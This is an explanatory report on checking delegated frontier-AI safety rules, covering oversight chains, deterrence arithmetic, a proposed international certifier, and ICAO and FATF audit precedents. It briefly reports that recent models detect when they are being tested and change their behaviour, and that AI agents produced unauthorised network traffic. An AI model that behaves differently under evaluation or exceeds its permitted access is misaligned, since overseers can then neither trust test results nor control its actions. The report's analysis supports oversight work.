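# How delegated safety rules for frontier AI are checked

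## Who applies AI safety rules, and what it means to check them

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train at great expense. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) uses the term only for models capable enough to put public safety at risk. Governments have begun to write safety rules for these models because of that risk. The rules cover dangers such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and models that act outside human control.

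The institution that writes a safety rule for frontier AI (the delegating body) usually leaves a regulator, state, auditor or company (the delegate) to apply it. A delegate applies a rule faithfully if it has adopted the rule, enforces it in practice, and does so in a way that serves the rule's purpose. The delegating body has trouble telling whether this happens, because the delegate knows far more about its own work. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that several of these problems are nested in frontier AI, where society relies on governments, governments rely on AI companies, and company boards rely on executives.

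### The chain of delegation

A complete chain would begin with an international body, but none has authority over national AI regulators. Trager and colleagues proposed one, modeled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for flying and leaves national authorities to apply them.

The next level is the national government. The US federal approach rests largely on voluntary, industry-led safeguards, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, and Congress has not passed the bills that would make outside audits and incident reports compulsory. One of these, the FRONTIER Act, would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the version co-sponsor Lori Trahan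 outlined in November 2026 would leave stricter state laws in force.

That leaves much of the responsibility to the states. New York has assigned its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, to a new office called DIGIT. A research centre at Binghamton University will help the office review developers' safety frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. Private auditors are the next level down. Illinois will require annual independent compliance audits from 2028, and California has passed SB 813, a law on private verifiers. The developer is at the lowest level. It runs most of the tests and, under California's SB 53, also writes the framework it must follow.

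A safety rule can change as each body passes it to the next. Suppose an international body agrees that nobody should release a model that gives real help to someone trying to make biological weapons. A national parliament turns this into a duty to assess the risk before releasing any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. This threshold is easy to administer, but it leaves out smaller models with the same abilities. A state agency with few staff asks each developer to file a document describing its assessment. One developer describes a test of 200 multiple-choice questions on virology and runs it, and an auditor confirms that it did what the document describes. All five followed the text they were given, but nobody has found out whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

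### Adoption, enforcement and purpose

Someone who checks a delegate can ask whether it has adopted the rule, whether it enforces the rule, and whether the rule, as enforced, achieves its purpose. These questions follow the proposal by Trager and colleagues for an international body that would examine whether a state has written the standards into law, whether it can reliably enforce them and, probably, whether its system reaches a defined set of outcomes. A state may be able to enforce a rule without doing so, so a checker would want to see enforcement cases as well as powers. The same questions apply to an auditor. Its manual may contain the standard while its staff skip the difficult steps, or its staff may carry out every step and still pass dangerous models.

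Adoption is by far the easiest to check, since a lawyer can do it from a desk. But checking it shows little about whether a rule achieves its purpose, because two gaps lie between adoption and purpose. Bromley and Powell, in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, a review of research on organisations, distinguish a gap between policy and practice, where people ignore the rule, from a gap between means and ends, where people follow the rule in full and it does not produce the result, as with the virology quiz. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from an advocacy group, describes a problem of this first kind in California, where the law binds developers to their own commitments but gives the state no systematic way to verify that they keep them. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, warn certifiers of much the same two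 failures.

Bromley and Powell think the gap between means and ends is the more common and more consequential of the two. They also warn that where nobody can see clearly how the means produce the ends, monitoring tends to make organisations more complex, keep them in permanent reform and draw resources away from their core goals. Frontier AI looks like such a case. Rost (2026) notes in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that recent models can detect when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour. An honest developer may therefore run every required test and learn less than it believes.

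A checker also can't just wait for results. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good regime leaves a 1% yearly chance of a catastrophe and a poor one leaves 3%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe is then about 95% under the good regime and 86% under the poor one. If an observer started out thinking the two regimes equally likely, five such years would shift the odds only to roughly 53 to 47 in favor of the good one. For rare harms, checkers therefore have to judge whether the rules serve their purpose from indirect evidence, such as near misses and whether tests detect dangers that experts deliberately planted.

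### Why governments delegate

Expertise is probably the main reason for delegating safety rules. Trager and colleagues observe that a few private organisations hold most of the technical knowledge needed to write standards. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) give a similar explanation of why California lets developers design their own risk practices while public bodies verify their claims. They add that legislating early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting leaves people exposed, so California asks developers to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. A local regulator can also respond to a violation faster than an international organisation can.

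Few states would let a foreign body give orders to their leading companies, which is also a reason to have domestic regulators deal with them. This fits the principle of subsidiarity in political theory, which holds that authority belongs at the lowest level that can exercise it effectively. Foreign inspectors who see how a model works could also take that knowledge home. Trager and colleagues mention the belief that states used the International Atomic Energy Agency to discover technological secrets, and their scheme leaves companies to domestic regulators partly to ease that fear.

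Delegating to states also lets governments learn from one another's experiments. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, made this argument at a panel in December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, replied that conflicting state requirements are costly, particularly for small businesses, and asked for one national standard. A single standard gives companies one text to follow and checkers the same text to check against, but any mistake in it applies to the whole country.

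California has left many decisions about AI safety to developers but may soon take over some of them. In November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom recommended that the state, rather than the companies, set baseline safety standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The recommendations are not yet law.

### Why delegates drift

A delegate has to spend money and staff time to apply the rules carefully, while most of the harm from a lapse falls on other people. Competition for business makes this worse, because an auditor that passes clients easily will tend to attract more of them, and a state may hope that a mild regulator brings in companies. Fiefia said that Utah lawmakers were considering how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Rosenbacke and colleagues retell the standard cautionary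 tale of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that took millions from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts before both firms collapsed.

Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, can happen without any payment. A supervisor may depend on those companies for information, access and trained people, and so hesitate to offend them. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that a paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, identifies capture as a danger in outside assessment of AI. Some delegates have different aims even without capture. A state government, for example, may care more about jobs at home than about a risk that would mostly affect other places.

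Others lack the skill. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods auditors use to evaluate them. Moving the work to federal agencies would not necessarily fix this. On the December panel, Alan Butler, a privacy advocate, questioned whether existing agencies have the expertise to oversee AI.

### The tools of checking

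A delegating body has roughly eight tools for finding out what its delegates do and for responding.

- Reporting: the delegate sends in documents, figures or notices of incidents. New York will require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a report contains only what its author noticed and chose to include.
- Accreditation: an outside body examines whether an auditor is competent and independent. In forestry, more than forty organisations certify wood under one set of standards, and a single body accredits them all.
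- Audit of the delegate: examiners study the regulator or auditor itself, including its powers, staff and case files. ICAO audits national aviation authorities in this way.
- Back-checks: someone else repeats part of the delegate's inspection to see whether the first report was true.
- Direct inspection: the delegating body visits the developer itself. This gets around an unreliable delegate, but it requires the expertise that delegation was supposed to save.
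- Whistleblowers: employees disclose what the paperwork does not show. They need protection against retaliation and somebody with the power to act on what they say.
- Publication: the delegating body releases its findings, so that journalists, customers and other governments can respond.
- Withdrawal of the delegated power: the delegating body takes the task back or gives it to someone else.

Most of these checks produce information, which may change nothing on its own. Rost, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, lists three conditions for accountability: others can observe the delegate's conduct, a competent body can make the delegate justify it, and that body can impose consequences. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology similarly said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools".

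### How much re-checking deters leniency

A simple model shows how the chance of a re-check and the size of the penalty work together. Suppose a delegate gains G from leniency, through lower costs or grateful clients. The delegating body re-checks a given piece of its work with probability p, a re-check finds the lapse with probability d, and the delegate then loses L. Leniency costs it p × d × L on average, so a delegate that weighs only gains and losses will apply the rule if

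p × d × L > G.

For example, if G = 10, L = 50 and d = 0.5, the condition becomes 25p > 10, so the delegating body has to re-check more than 40% of the work. If better re-checkers raise d to 0.8, it has to re-check more than 25%. If d falls to 0.2, re-checking everything only makes the expected loss equal to the gain, and at any lower d the expected loss is always smaller than the gain. This suggests that a delegating body should consider the quality of its re-checks before their frequency.

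A larger penalty L can replace more frequent checks, provided the delegate expects to incur it. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had broad powers and voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years but never used its strongest power. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. The penalty can also be too small to matter. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million, or at most 0.2% of that revenue. By itself, that fine would not deter a developer that saves more than $1 million by skipping a test, even if the state were certain to find out.

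The most important thing the model leaves out is honest incompetence. A delegate that believes it is applying the rule has no gain from leniency to weigh against a penalty, so it satisfies the condition at any positive level of re-checking and still gets the work wrong. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2026, when engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic from the company's AI agents in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A heavier penalty would probably not have shortened that delay. A re-check can still expose this kind of failure if the re-checkers know something the delegate does not, but d is close to zero when both have the same blind spot.

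The model also assumes that the delegate knows p and that re-checkers never report a lapse where there was none. False alarms would push delegates to be needlessly strict. It also assumes that the delegating body wants to find lapses, but a government that has publicly praised its own scheme may not want to.

### How losses add up over layers

If a national regulator, a state agency and an auditor each pass on 90% of what a rule requires, and their failures are independent, about 73% (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) gets through. With five such layers, about 59% does. The 90% is illustrative, not a measurement. The three-layer result would be 90% if all three missed the same difficult tenth of the requirements, and 70% if each missed a different tenth.

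Re-checks can recover only part of the loss. With the earlier values, a delegating body that re-checks 40% of the work and finds half the lapses in it will catch a fifth of all lapses, which raises the 73% to about 78%. Re-checking slightly more than 40% should deter most deliberate lapses. If the lapses are honest mistakes, however, the delegating body gains only those five points until someone teaches the delegates to do the work better.

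## A proposed international body that would certify national AI regulators

In 2023, Trager and colleagues proposed that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to check national AI regulators, an approach they call jurisdictional certification. The IAIO would set minimum safety standards and certify the states that apply them, and certified states would restrict their AI trade with the rest. National regulators would continue to supervise companies and individual AI models, which the IAIO would not certify. Trager and colleagues modeled the proposal on ICAO, on the UN's shipping regulator, the International Maritime Organization, and on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering.

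The proposal covers only civilian AI, which excludes systems that a state builds under its own authority for military or intelligence use. It starts with civilian AI because companies build most of the leading models and because arms control is slow and often fails. However, a state could remove a dangerous project from the IAIO's oversight by handing it to the armed forces.

### What the IAIO would examine

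The International AI Organization (IAIO) would look at a state's laws, its ability to enforce them and probably its results. On results, Trager and colleagues point to the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which judges countries against 11 outcomes that a working system should produce.

The proposal does not list the equivalent results for AI. One candidate is that the national regulator knew about every large training run before it began. The IAIO could test this by tracking where AI chips are and who owns them, a task the proposal treats as optional. A state with 50,000 advanced chips and no reported training runs would at least have to explain how the chips were being used.

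Researchers have begun to grade national AI rules from outside. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) compares eight jurisdictions, including the United States, China and the European Union, and gives no credit for simply having more computing power or a larger AI industry. For rules on AI agents, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reserves its two highest grades for countries that have taken regulatory action as well as written rules. It grades cross-border cooperation and enforcement using public searches, which can turn up a law or a fine but not what an inspector overlooked. The IAIO would need access to a regulator's staff and case files to find such oversights.

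### Three licences

Trager and colleagues would leave states some freedom in how they meet the standards. They sketch one possible system, in which each state issues three kinds of licence.

- Models: a developer needs a licence to train or release a model above a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps of training. It tells the regulator in advance about its training methods, data and hardware, and either the developer or a third party evaluates the risks. The regulator must be able to check that the project really ran on the declared hardware.
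- Firms: a company that trains models above a certain amount of computing, for which the authors give no figure, needs a licence of its own. To get one, it shows that its systems are secure, that it follows guidance on sharing models, and that it has complied with the rules before.
- Data centres: a site with more than about 1,000 specialised chips may not provide computing power to unlicensed firms or projects. It accounts for the chips it buys, protects models from theft, and reports customers who train frontier models.

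The licences give a regulator two reports of the same training run, one from the developer and one from the data centre. A developer can therefore hide a run only if the data centre does not report it either, which is easier to arrange if the developer owns the data centre.

The proposed threshold of 10^24 operations was low even in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts GPT-4's training at 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the threshold. The FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 is 100 times the proposed one. The size of the largest training runs in late 2026 has to be estimated. Belfield thought runs 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's were possible by 2030. If growth is steady, runs would be 100 times as large as GPT-4's halfway through that period, so the largest would now use about 2 × 10^27 operations, or 2,000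 times the proposed threshold.

Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the threshold over time, but the direction isn't obvious. More efficient algorithms let developers reach a dangerous ability with less computing power, which is a reason to lower it. Belfield expects the threshold to rise, so that it affects only a few frontier systems. He concedes that regulating by ability would be more direct, but developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

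The data-centre threshold fits the original figure fairly well. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, roughly the rate of an Nvidia H100 in training, 1,000 chips need about 29 days to perform 10^24 operations and about eight years to perform 10^26. A government that raised the model threshold could therefore raise the chip threshold too, unless developers split their runs across many small sites. To guard against that, Trager and colleagues suggest that regulators consider the distance between chips and the speed of their connections.

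### Enforcement through trade

The IAIO would announce which states it had certified, but it could not fine or ban anyone. Certified states would use their own laws to allow the import or sale of AI products only if every state in the supply chain had a certificate. This would cover a chatbot trained in an uncertified state and other goods that depend on AI from there. Certified states could also refuse to export chips, models and other inputs to uncertified ones.

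Governments already restrict chip exports for other reasons. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the US, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese companies from using the chips through data centres abroad. Trager and colleagues would make exports also depend on the quality of a country's AI regulation. A certificate would probably be necessary but not sufficient for receiving chips, since governments could still refuse for other reasons.

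In a stronger version of the scheme, a state must write the trade restrictions into its own law before it can receive a certificate. A shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* by Trager, Kreps and Harack, goes further and makes the import ban one of the standards from the start, with the export ban as a possible addition.

The stronger version is meant to solve a free-rider problem. A state that punishes another for breaking an agreement loses trade and goodwill, while every member enjoys the benefit, so each member would rather leave the job to someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that ten states belong to the scheme, and that a member that enforces the bans loses 2 but brings each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 0.5. The benefits total 5, but the enforcing member ends up 1.5 worse off, so it chooses not to enforce the bans.

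Now suppose a member that stops enforcing loses its certificate, and with it access to the other members' markets, which is worth 2 to that member. It will keep enforcing, because 2 is more than 1.5. Members that wanted to stop enforcing together would first have to agree to change the rules, so the difficulty of acting collectively now protects the scheme.

The departure of one large market could undo this. If that market accounts for 40% of the trade at stake, a member that gives up enforcement loses only 1.2 from being shut out of the remaining members' markets, less than the 1.5 it saves. Enforcement also becomes more expensive, because the remaining members must now ban AI products from the market that left. Each departure therefore makes the next more attractive. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that a few key markets could set off such a cascade, after which the scheme would fall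 back to its weaker version or collapse.

The reversal also depends on whether the IAIO would withdraw a certificate from a powerful member. If it hesitated, the free-rider problem would move from national governments to the IAIO's own board, where each board member could hope that someone else would raise the matter.

Some evidence supports linking treaties to trade. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, but that those with enforcement provisions tied to trade or finance were the most likely to succeed. However, states may accept such provisions mainly where they already want to cooperate, so the provisions may explain less of the success than the comparison suggests. Trager and colleagues also say that requiring enforcement in domestic law has worked well in parts of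 shipping regulation.

Trade law is a smaller obstacle, according to the paper. World Trade Organization rules let states restrict trade for safety or security reasons if the restriction is not disguised protectionism. A panel judging whether a restriction is necessary would weigh the importance of the goal, how much the restriction contributes to it, how much it limits trade, and whether a milder measure is reasonably available. According to the paper, an AI import ban would probably pass if it reduced the risk effectively. That condition may be hard to meet for software, which can cross a border without passing through customs.

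### Inspections on request, and the fear of losing secrets

Many smaller states could not afford a technical agency for AI. Trager and colleagues would therefore let a state ask the IAIO to monitor its companies directly. The IAIO's staff would do the technical work, and the state would impose any penalties. This would spread the cost of expertise and might be more convincing to outsiders. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), who compared his agency's inspections to those of an elevator company. He said that a sign saying the owner of the house had inspected the elevator might not have the same credibility as one from the company.

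When certifying a state that uses this service, the IAIO would partly be judging its own inspections. Under the proposal, separate parts of the organisation would handle the two tasks, but certification might also cost less for states that use the service. The IAIO should ensure that this saving does not come from skipping the independent examination that gives the certificate its value.

States with frontier developers would be unlikely to make such a request, for fear that inspectors would take training methods and data. Under the proposal, the national regulator examines the developer and tells the IAIO how it regulates, without revealing how the models work. This limits what the IAIO can discover, since a regulator cannot report something it missed.

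The firewall does not protect every secret either, because the IAIO may need to know some secrets to set good standards. If a developer found a way to train models ten times as efficiently, a training run of 10^24 operations could produce a model that used to require 10^25, and the IAIO might want to lower its threshold. It would know to do so only if someone revealed the advance, or at least its size.

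Trager and colleagues suggest that the IAIO handle material from national intelligence services as the IAEA does. Only a few IAEA staff see such material, they sign nondisclosure agreements, and the agency punishes leaks. Governments can also brief its director general in private. A state could instead recommend a standard to the IAIO without explaining why, though other states might then find the recommendation less persuasive. Trager and colleagues expect these measures to ease the problem but not fully solve it.

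### An agency that inspects developers itself

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, using the IAEA as his starting point. The agency would promote access to AI, share AI's benefits, develop safeguards and monitor whether states comply. He expects it to develop in stages, starting with cooperation between national AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) and ending with trials of audits and inspections at data centres. A companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, would bar countries from importing advanced AI chips unless the agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI.

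Belfield's plan overlaps a good deal with the IAIO, since both would certify national systems and use access to chips as the reward. The main difference is that Belfield's international inspectors would eventually enter data centres, so they would depend less on the national regulator's account. This would also take a layer out of the chain, leaving one fewer place where part of the rule can get lost.

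Belfield believes chips make such an agency practical. Each of the goods controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an export-control arrangement, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. He also describes how an auditor could check chips without seeing what they compute. The auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that does not answer in time may be in use for an unreported training run. This would protect commercial secrets, but it would only help detect hidden runs. Inspectors would still need to examine a reported model to know whether it was dangerous.

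The approach assumes that frontier AI will keep needing huge, visible concentrations of chips. Belfield says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if developers could spread training across distant sites or if better algorithms sharply reduced the computing power they need.

Trager and colleagues have other doubts about using the IAEA as a model. The agency refers violations to the UN Security Council, whose response is slow and highly political. Its inspections under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty also verify only the claims of states without nuclear weapons. In AI, the states most in need of inspection are also the most able to refuse it. I think direct inspection is the stronger check in theory but the harder one to get, at least while the United States and China see AI as a contest between them.

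### Few hosts, and rivals among them

The IAIO faces much the same problem, since it also needs those two governments to agree. Trager and colleagues admit that powerful states' interests diverge more over AI than they did over aviation or nuclear power. They propose reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology, and say that a smaller group of states could start without the others.

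However, very few states host frontier developers. In 2022 figures reproduced in the paper, the United States had 16 significant machine-learning systems, the United Kingdom had eight and China had three, while no other country had more than two. Many of these systems were well below the frontier, so frontier development may be even more concentrated. Having few hosts makes the IAIO's examinations cheaper but each host harder to replace. If the United States stayed out, the other members would mostly be certifying regulators with no frontier developer to regulate, and their import bans would cut them off from many of the best models.

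The other states may still have some leverage. In October 2026, Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr argued that middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the European Union should open their combined markets only to AI that meets agreed safety requirements, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The requirements would include independent audits and testing before release. Like the IAIO proposal, this plan makes market access conditional, but AI companies would have to meet the condition, so an American developer could comply even if its government refused to take part. The middle powers would themselves have to check developers, and LaForge and Orr suggest that they share testing facilities to do so.

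### Slow audits and borderless software

An international audit may take years to arrange, while AI changes in months. On Belfield's projection, the largest training runs would grow about fiftyfold between audits held three years apart. Trager and colleagues reply that a private or public-private standards body could revise its rules often, and that the rules could require national regulators to react just as quickly.

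Another advantage of certifying regulators is that their powers and procedures change less from year to year than the models do. Their technical skill can go out of date quickly, though. A regulator that could competently test the models of 2023 might be unable to tell when a newer model is behaving well only because it has detected the test. A certificate would therefore need to expire after a short time, or the IAIO would need to review it after a serious incident.

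Software creates a more basic difficulty for the import ban. If an engineer at a car company uses a model from an uncertified state to write part of a braking program, the finished car looks the same to a customs officer. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods and say export controls will have to evolve. They also mention methods for marking digital goods and tracing their history, similar to the records used to trace certified wood from forest to shop. These methods would help suppliers prove where their products came from, but a dishonest supplier could leave the history out.

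The ban would work better against companies that sell AI openly. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines 20 ways to govern AI while people are using it and finds that a single national government could use 16 of them. A regulator could impose seven of them directly, including identity checks on customers, a licence for each deployment and filters on what a model produces. But it can bind a foreign provider only when the provider sells or operates in its territory. A certified state could block a foreign company's paid service but would struggle to stop someone from running a downloaded copy of the same model. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so the copy might never run in a data centre large enough to need a licence.

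The scheme therefore probably depends most on controlling training, where the hardware is large and easy to see. Import bans would mainly put pressure on governments, and could do so even if some banned imports got through.

### Official steps in 2026

Trager and colleagues hoped that governments would agree on the structure of the regime within six months of a global summit. Progress has been much slower. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). By the end of October, PYMNTS reported that more than 30 political leaders supported an international AI agency. Governments may next have a chance to turn this support into a plan at the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

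The United States and China separately agreed that September to hold talks about AI's risks and benefits and create a channel to warn each other of serious incidents. The White House announcement did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information the two sides would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). Agreement on how to test models would be useful to any future certifier, but these arrangements do not let either country check the other's regulator.

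At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, President Trump rejected that sort of arrangement, opposing global rules that he said could constrain AI, while President Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that China's foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have a central role. Trager and colleagues left open whether the IAIO should belong to the UN, so even governments that support an international body might disagree about where to put it.

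Trump and Xi reached an understanding about military AI, which Trager and colleagues had expected to be the harder subject. Bessent said they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). However, a shared principle is easier to accept than an inspection, and his account includes no way to verify the agreement.

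The incident channel may do more for certification than the summits have. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other, and would probably need technical staff. Two national reporting systems with a common threshold would be a small part of what the IAIO was meant to certify. Each side could also roughly check whether the other's system worked by comparing the other's warnings with the incidents it detected on its own networks.

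## How governments are audited in aviation and in the fight against money laundering

Two of the organisations that an international AI certifier would copy have checked governments for decades. ICAO began auditing national aviation regulators in 1999, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has evaluated governments' measures against money laundering since the 1990s.

### What ICAO's auditors ask

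ICAO's auditors work from a standard list of questions, which had 790 entries in the edition they used from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. Each question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of a regulatory system. Five cover what a state has to set up: an aviation law, detailed regulations, an authority with enough money and staff, qualified inspectors, and technical guidance for them. The other three cover what the authority then does: license companies and people, keep inspecting them, and get problems fixed. ICAO calls the first group "establishment" and the second "implementation", which is roughly the distinction between adopting a rule and enforcing it.

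The auditors check whether the state has a programme for inspecting every airline, tracks the faults it finds, and has a procedure for fining or suspending airlines that do not correct them. Some questions cover the people to whom the state delegates its checks. Many states appoint outside examiners to test pilots, and appoint doctors to certify that pilots are fit to fly. ICAO found that most states had no effective system for supervising the examiners, and that about 45% had none for the doctors.

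The state has to supply the evidence. If the auditors can't obtain enough of it, they mark the question "not satisfactory", and the mark stays until the state has resolved every deficiency in the finding and ICAO has verified this. The overall score, called effective implementation, is

satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100.

A state that satisfies 490 of 700 applicable questions scores 70%. Every question has the same weight, so a missing manual can lower a state's score as much as a missing inspection programme. ICAO partly corrects for this with two further scores, one for the three implementation elements and one for the "priority" questions that relate most directly to operational safety.

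Whatever a state's score, the auditors can also declare a "significant safety concern" if the state lets an airline, airport or other licence holder keep operating below the minimum standards and this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. ICAO says that such a concern does not necessarily point to a fault at a particular company, even though the definition requires an immediate risk. It probably says this because it audits only the regulator and wants passengers to consult their own governments about individual airlines.

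The public can use ICAO's *USOAP Results* to compare a state's score in each of eight technical areas with the world average. A separate ICAO page lists the states with an open safety concern. The detailed findings behind a concern go to all member governments but not to the public, so a journalist can see that a regulator scored poorly on airworthiness without seeing why.

### Better laws, and less progress on inspections

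The worldwide average reached 69% in 2025, according to ICAO. In 2014, it was about 62% among the 159 states with comparable data. Most of the improvement was in what states had set up.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9 | 78.3 | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | 65.8 | 74.9 | +9.1 |
| Authority and functions | 60.8 | 72.6 | +11.8 |
| Qualified staff | 48.5 | 63.2 | +14.7 |
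| Technical guidance | 63.8 | 71.7 | +7.9 |
| Licensing and approval | 69.4 | 74.0 | +4.6 |
| Continuing inspection | 58.6 | 63.1 | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1 | 57.1 | +2.0 |

Scores on the five establishment elements rose by an average of 9.6 points, and scores on the three implementation elements rose by 3.7. The gap between the two groups grew from less than two points to more than seven. In West and Central Africa, the average score rose from 68 to 83 for aviation law and from 29 to 36 for resolving safety problems.

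Part of the reason may be how ICAO confirms corrections. It can check a new law or manual from its headquarters, but it generally has to send people to see whether inspections take place. A state that wants a better score quickly will therefore start with the documents. This can also be a sensible order, since inspectors need legal powers to do their work, but ten years is a long time for inspections to lag behind the documents.

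### Nigeria's corrections

ICAO audited Nigeria in August and September 2023 and gave it a score of 70.12%. The Nigerian authorities analysed the causes of the failures and drew up corrective plans, which ICAO accepted. In April 2026 an ICAO team spent a week in Abuja checking the results and raised the score to 91.45%, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026). If the applicable questions stayed the same, Nigeria fixed about 70% of its failures in 31 months.

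However, the new score comes from a "validation mission", which checks whether a state has corrected earlier findings. It does not repeat the whole audit, so it would probably miss a decline in an area where Nigeria passed in 2023. Such a mission can also close a safety concern. Zimbabwe resolved one about its air navigation services in August 2026, according to ATC News' *Zimbabwe successfully resolves its International Civil Aviation Organization Significant Safety Concerns (SSC)* (2026).

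### How importing states give the audits force

ICAO cannot ground an airline, but countries can refuse to let it in. The European Union's June 2026 list bans 154 airlines. It bans 126 because the aviation authorities of the 16 countries that certified them provide inadequate oversight, and only six because of serious faults at the airline itself, according to The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026). The other 22 are Russian. A careful airline in one of the 16 countries therefore loses access to the EU because of its regulator.

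The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has run its own programme, the International Aviation Safety Assessment, since 1992. The FAA checks whether the regulator of each country whose airlines serve the United States meets ICAO's standards, and puts the country in Category 1 if it does and Category 2 if it doesn't. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing US routes, under closer inspection, but may not add new ones. American airlines must also stop selling seats on these airlines' flights under American flight numbers.

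The FAA downgraded Mexico's safety rating in May 2021 and restored it in September 2023. For more than two years, while travel was recovering from the pandemic, Mexican airlines could not open new routes between Mexico and the United States, their largest foreign market, but their American competitors could. As intended, this gave the Mexican airlines a strong reason to want a better regulator at home. But the downgrade also benefited companies the FAA regulates, so a country in Mexico's position may suspect that their interests influenced the decision. ICAO's separate audits give the country some protection, because it can point to them if their findings differ from the FAA's.

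### Two grades for fighting money laundering

The FATF separates law from practice more sharply than ICAO does. Its 40 recommendations require governments, among other things, to criminalize money laundering and make banks identify their customers. In a mutual evaluation, experts from other governments read a country's laws, visit its authorities and banks, and draft a report that the member governments debate and adopt.

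The report grades the country's technical compliance with each recommendation on a four-level scale from compliant to non-compliant. It also grades effectiveness on each of 11 "immediate outcomes", using a four-level scale from high to low. The outcomes include whether the authorities prosecute launderers, whether criminals lose their profits, and whether criminals can hide behind companies with secret owners. A statute alone is not enough to earn an effectiveness grade. The assessors ask for cases, convictions and sums confiscated, and judge them against the size of the country's problem.

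The two grades differ widely. In its 2022 *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, the FATF found that 76% of countries had satisfactorily put the recommendations into law, up from 36% in 2012. On the hidden ownership of companies, 52% had the necessary laws, but only 9% were achieving the intended outcome. If the FATF had graded only the laws, about four-fifths of the countries with the necessary ownership laws would have looked successful even though criminals could still use anonymous companies there.

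A poor evaluation can put a country on one of two public lists. The grey list is for countries that have agreed to a plan for correcting their failures and accept closer monitoring until they finish it. The black list is for the most serious cases, which in 2025 were North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. The FATF asks governments to make their banks take extra care with business from these countries and, in the worst cases, to restrict it. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country became a candidate for listing if, for example, it received one of the two lower grades on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including the lowest grade on at least two. Weak enforcement could therefore get a country listed even if its laws were good.

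### Whether the audits work

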